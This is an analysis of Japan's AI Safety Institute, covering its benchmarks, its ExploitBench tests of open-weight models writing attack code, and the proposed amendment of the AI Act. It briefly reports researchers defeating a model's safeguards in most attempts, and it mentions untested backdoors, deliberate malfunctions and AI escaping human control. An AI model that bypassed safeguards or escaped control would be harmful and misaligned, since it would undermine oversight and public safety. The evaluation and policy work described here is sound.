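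Accounts differ on whether Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries, not including Japan, and says the declaration is open to new endorsements. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same six. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Takaichi did not sign. But the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

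The Dutch list may be the later one. The Dutch and French versions both include a call for progress on "verification", a word missing from the same passage in the Canadian version. Japan may therefore have joined after the first list went out, but the wording alone is not enough to be sure.

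## What J-AISI tests and how far it covers catastrophic risk

A common framework for evaluating frontier models helps only institutes that can do the testing. J-AISI published its first results on AI hacking skills in October 2026, but most of the tests it is developing are for everyday uses of AI in Japan.

### Benchmarks and trials for everyday AI

JAI-Trust, J-AISI's project to build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for generative AI, has eight groups. They presented their work at a public event in May 2026, which almost 500 people attended, Akinai reports. Their subjects are:

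- bias
- risks that arise from conversations with AI
- misinformation and disinformation
- problems specific to one field of use
- jailbreaking
- leaks of information
- AI agents
- security

No group is devoted to weapons or loss of control, but three could cover part of these risks. For example, a jailbreaking test can include requests for help with a weapon, and a test of agents can check whether they stay within their instructions. Such tests mainly measure how well a product's safeguards hold, but an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and use the capabilities they were blocking.

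The guides lack pass marks, but buyers could partly make up for this by using the benchmarks to compare products. The Cabinet Office also wants J-AISI to use what it learns from the project to support an independent certification system.

J-AISI has also run trials with businesses since March 2025 to work out how to evaluate AI in particular industries. The trials began with health care and robotics. In a plan published on 6 October 2026, J-AISI added education and geographic AI, which works with maps and other location data. It chose the four fields because they attract international interest and Japan is strong in them. Two more groups work on data quality and on checking whether products meet a standard, both of which all four fields need.

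J-AISI's list of risks for schools includes emotional dependence on a chatbot and "metacognitive laziness", in which pupils stop monitoring their own thinking. Teachers need advice on such problems, and few frontier testers are likely to provide it. But this is trustworthiness work, and the government would learn very little from it about whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid.

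### The evaluations of attack code

J-AISI came closest to testing for catastrophic risk when it measured how well open-weight models write attack code, programs that exploit a flaw in other software. On 2 October 2026 it published results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. J-AISI concluded that advanced attack-code skills had spread to open-weight models only to a "limited" extent at the time of the evaluation.

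Four weeks later J-AISI published a test of the next version, GLM-5.3, with a very different result. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that J-AISI used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google Chrome and other browsers. The model writes attack code and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code to see what it achieves.

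Results fall into five levels. At the highest level, the attacker can control which instruction the program executes next or, for the full 16 points, make it run any code the attacker chooses. J-AISI generally gave each model one attempt per task, with a limit of 300 exchanges.

GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, far below its predecessor. J-AISI checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the grading tool, so any attack code it had written there earned nothing. J-AISI then changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and results to the model. All three affected how the software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether the model could see its earlier reasoning at the next step. J-AISI retested both GLM models and got these results:

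| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks reaching the top three levels | Tasks reaching the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

The score for Opus 4.8 is the same as in the first evaluation, so J-AISI apparently did not retest it with the new settings, and the comparison may be slightly unfair to Opus. The new score for GLM-5.3 is credible because other testers got similar ones. Z.ai reported about 8.70. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of J-AISI, reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task.

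J-AISI cautioned against reading too much into high scores. It tested V8 on its own, without the further defences that an attacker would have to get past in a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the models may have seen solutions during training, and the test did not measure whether they could find new flaws. J-AISI also warned that a low score does not prove that a model lacks a skill, because attackers can give an open-weight model different tools and instructions. Its own first result for GLM-5.3 illustrates this.

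The second half of J-AISI's report addresses companies, its usual audience. J-AISI suggests that they use such results, alongside existing severity scores and records of flaws that attackers already use, to help decide which software flaws to fix first. It has not tested whether this improves their decisions.

### Comparison with British and American tests

British and American tests had made GLM-5.2 sound more capable than J-AISI's did. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks, as described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven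 months older. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

These findings do not contradict J-AISI's. J-AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are newer than the models GLM-5.2 had matched in the foreign tests. If the leaders are improving quickly, a model only a few months behind them can still score much lower than the latest one.

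The tests also measured different skills. ExploitBench covers one difficult skill, while the British short tasks range from beginner to expert level and include cryptography and attacks on websites. British testers also allowed five attempts at each task. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, likewise found GLM-5.2 strongest on self-contained technical tasks.

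The British and American institutes got a result much like J-AISI's when they also used ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers their July test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The choice of benchmark therefore probably explains much of the difference between the institutes' results.

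The bigger problem with J-AISI's "limited" verdict is that it was out of date when J-AISI published it. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. J-AISI corrected its account within a month, but a government that relied on its first report would have underestimated the danger.

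J-AISI's tests also cover only part of an attack. Britain's institute tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, and has to keep making its tests harder. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the British institute's hardest simulated network.

In 2026, J-AISI had yet to start testing for other catastrophic risks. In April, the Cabinet Office noted that J-AISI was not checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. J-AISI plans to have tests in place by fiscal 2028 for whether AI can help make chemical and biological weapons. Its roadmap groups these with tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement.

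### The plans to strengthen J-AISI

The ruling party's digital policy committee had called for a different kind of institute in December 2025. Its proposal's two urgent goals were for developers worldwide to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release, and for J-AISI to become better at evaluating AI-driven cyberattacks and defences. The committee wanted J-AISI to rely on other Japanese bodies for technical work at first and build its own capacity later.

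The Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan adopts much of this. J-AISI would check whether new models, including new products from companies that have signed memoranda with it, could be misused to cause serious harm. It would start with language models and move on to agents and robots. But the main items in J-AISI's memorandum with Anthropic are sharing information, developing tests and exchanging views on trends, and they don't include testing before release.

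The spending plan is also less ambitious than the party's proposal. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provides money for methods of checking AI output (mainly in Japanese), guidelines for agents, and research on robot safety. Its funding for evaluating frontier models before release covers a study and early work towards a dedicated test facility.

Prime Minister Takaichi made frontier evaluation a more explicit aim on 10 July. According to her office, she told ministers that the government would revise the AI Act and related rules, and strengthen J-AISI, so that it could evaluate high-performance AI. At a meeting on 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara instructed the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to press ahead with the revisions and with strengthening J-AISI, according to an official summary. Neither Takaichi nor Kihara explained what J-AISI's new powers would be.

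### The proposed amendment of the AI Act

On 28 October, a seven-member government working group began discussing changes to the AI Act, which sets no penalties. The group reports to the government's AI strategy panel, which included Murakami when it first met in September 2025.

At the group's second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed binding rules only for certain risks from AI above a certain level of performance, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. Existing laws and voluntary guidelines would cover everything else. The group's outline of 18 November lists five things for the new law to include, according to the same newspaper:

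- a duty on providers to take measures that keep their AI safe
- a duty to report serious harm, and to supply information when the state asks for it
- power for the state to recommend safety measures and to order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duties or disobeying an order
- a larger role for J-AISI

The group calls the penalties "indirect". A company that neglected its safeguards would face a penalty only if the state then asked it for information or told it to fix the problem, and it refused. One passage suggests that ignoring a recommendation would be enough, but the list of contents mentions only orders, so the group still has to decide when a penalty would apply.

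The duties would cover cyberattacks, terrorism with CBRNE weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI, where these could seriously disrupt society. This is very close to how J-AISI's foreign counterparts understand catastrophic risk. "Unexpected behaviour" is vague, but it could include an AI that escapes human control. Bias and privacy would stay under existing rules.

The law would cover providers, including foreign companies, whose AI could play a central part in causing such harm and had a certain amount of use in Japan. A company that only built someone else's model into its product would probably have lighter duties, since the group expects the original provider to make the model safe.

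Under the outline, the law would also let the government act earlier than it can now, by collecting information when serious harm has happened or is likely. Google wanted any duty to report incidents limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, and opposed new duties before release. Anthropic's Japanese office called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced models, including risk reports every six months. SB Intuitions asked the government to protect trade secrets and apply the law equally to foreign companies, so that Japanese developers would not carry the burden alone.

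Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme. The outline puts the duties on companies that provide AI as a service, but an attacker can run GLM-5.3 on a private computer. An order to Z.ai would not remove copies people had already downloaded. A member of the working group raised the related problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

On 27 November the government presented an outline of a draft bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government intends to finalise the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

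The working group's outline did not set a performance threshold, the size of the penalties or a date for the bill, and it did not explain what J-AISI's larger role would be. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10^25 computing operations, and the American state laws the group examined start at 10^26. One member expected the computing power needed for a given ability to fall, and wanted the law to take measured abilities into account as well. If the group accepts that, J-AISI is the obvious candidate to measure them.

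### The arguments over scope

Murakami wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, which favours a broad remit for J-AISI. The Cabinet Office states the same aim in its April plan, and expects trustworthy products to improve people's lives and help solve social problems. On this view, a hospital or factory that cannot tell whether an AI product is safe will avoid it or use it badly, and J-AISI can help with both.

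Another argument for leaving frontier testing to others is practical. Britain and the United States already do it, with better access to the leading models, while foreign institutes have less reason to examine how AI behaves in Japanese schools and clinics. Anthropic's Japanese office has asked for a system in which several countries would accept the same evaluation of a model. Such a system could spare J-AISI from repeating British or American work.

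But Japan would then depend on tests that other governments design for their own purposes. The Cabinet Office describes the American institute as more focused on competitiveness and national security since it changed its name in June 2025. The institute's tasks include assessing AI from rival countries. Japan may share many of those concerns, but it cannot expect the Americans to test whatever it needs. And if the amended law lets the state order a company to make a model safer, officials will need evidence they can understand and defend. J-AISI's trouble with GLM-5.3 shows that even running a benchmark developed by others takes practice.

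The ruling party's committee argues most directly for concentrating on frontier models, and it uses Britain's institute as its benchmark. That institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, it shifted its focus from general qualities such as transparency and reliability to the use of AI for cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime. UK AISI gives a strong reason for urgency in its work on open-weight models: nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. By contrast, the owner of a biased hiring system can switch it off, although such a system also does real harm.

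The working group's reasoning also supports a narrower focus, because existing law deals with everyday harms better than with the development of models. One member warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law. But a hospital that is legally barred from leaking patients' data still needs to know how to test a chatbot for leaks, so J-AISI's guides and trials would be useful even if the new law did not cover everyday risks. The committee wanted J-AISI to evaluate the appropriateness of AI broadly as well as its security.

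The debate is mainly about priorities, since few people in it want J-AISI to drop either job. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office sorts foreign institutes into three models. Britain and the United States build testing skills inside government, the European Union enforces rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea provide practical guidance with the help of researchers. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to take the best of all three. That is a lot to ask of a small institute, and people consulted on the plan said J-AISI should set priorities that fit its resources and timetable.

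A small institute can still test frontier models. The American institute tests them before release with only about 30 staff and a budget of about ¥1.5 billion, according to 2024 figures in the Cabinet Office's comparison. Individual tests can also be cheap. J-AISI estimated that running GLM-5.3 through all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost about $679. Skilled testers and early access to models are probably harder to get than money for computing.

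J-AISI could free capacity for frontier work by leaving more everyday work to its partners. The National Institute of Informatics already produces data for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, and J-AISI has supplied that data to other countries under its own name. The Cabinet Office wants to map what the partner bodies do and have J-AISI consider how to fill the gaps. It judges the largest gaps to be in national security and in testing frontier models before release.
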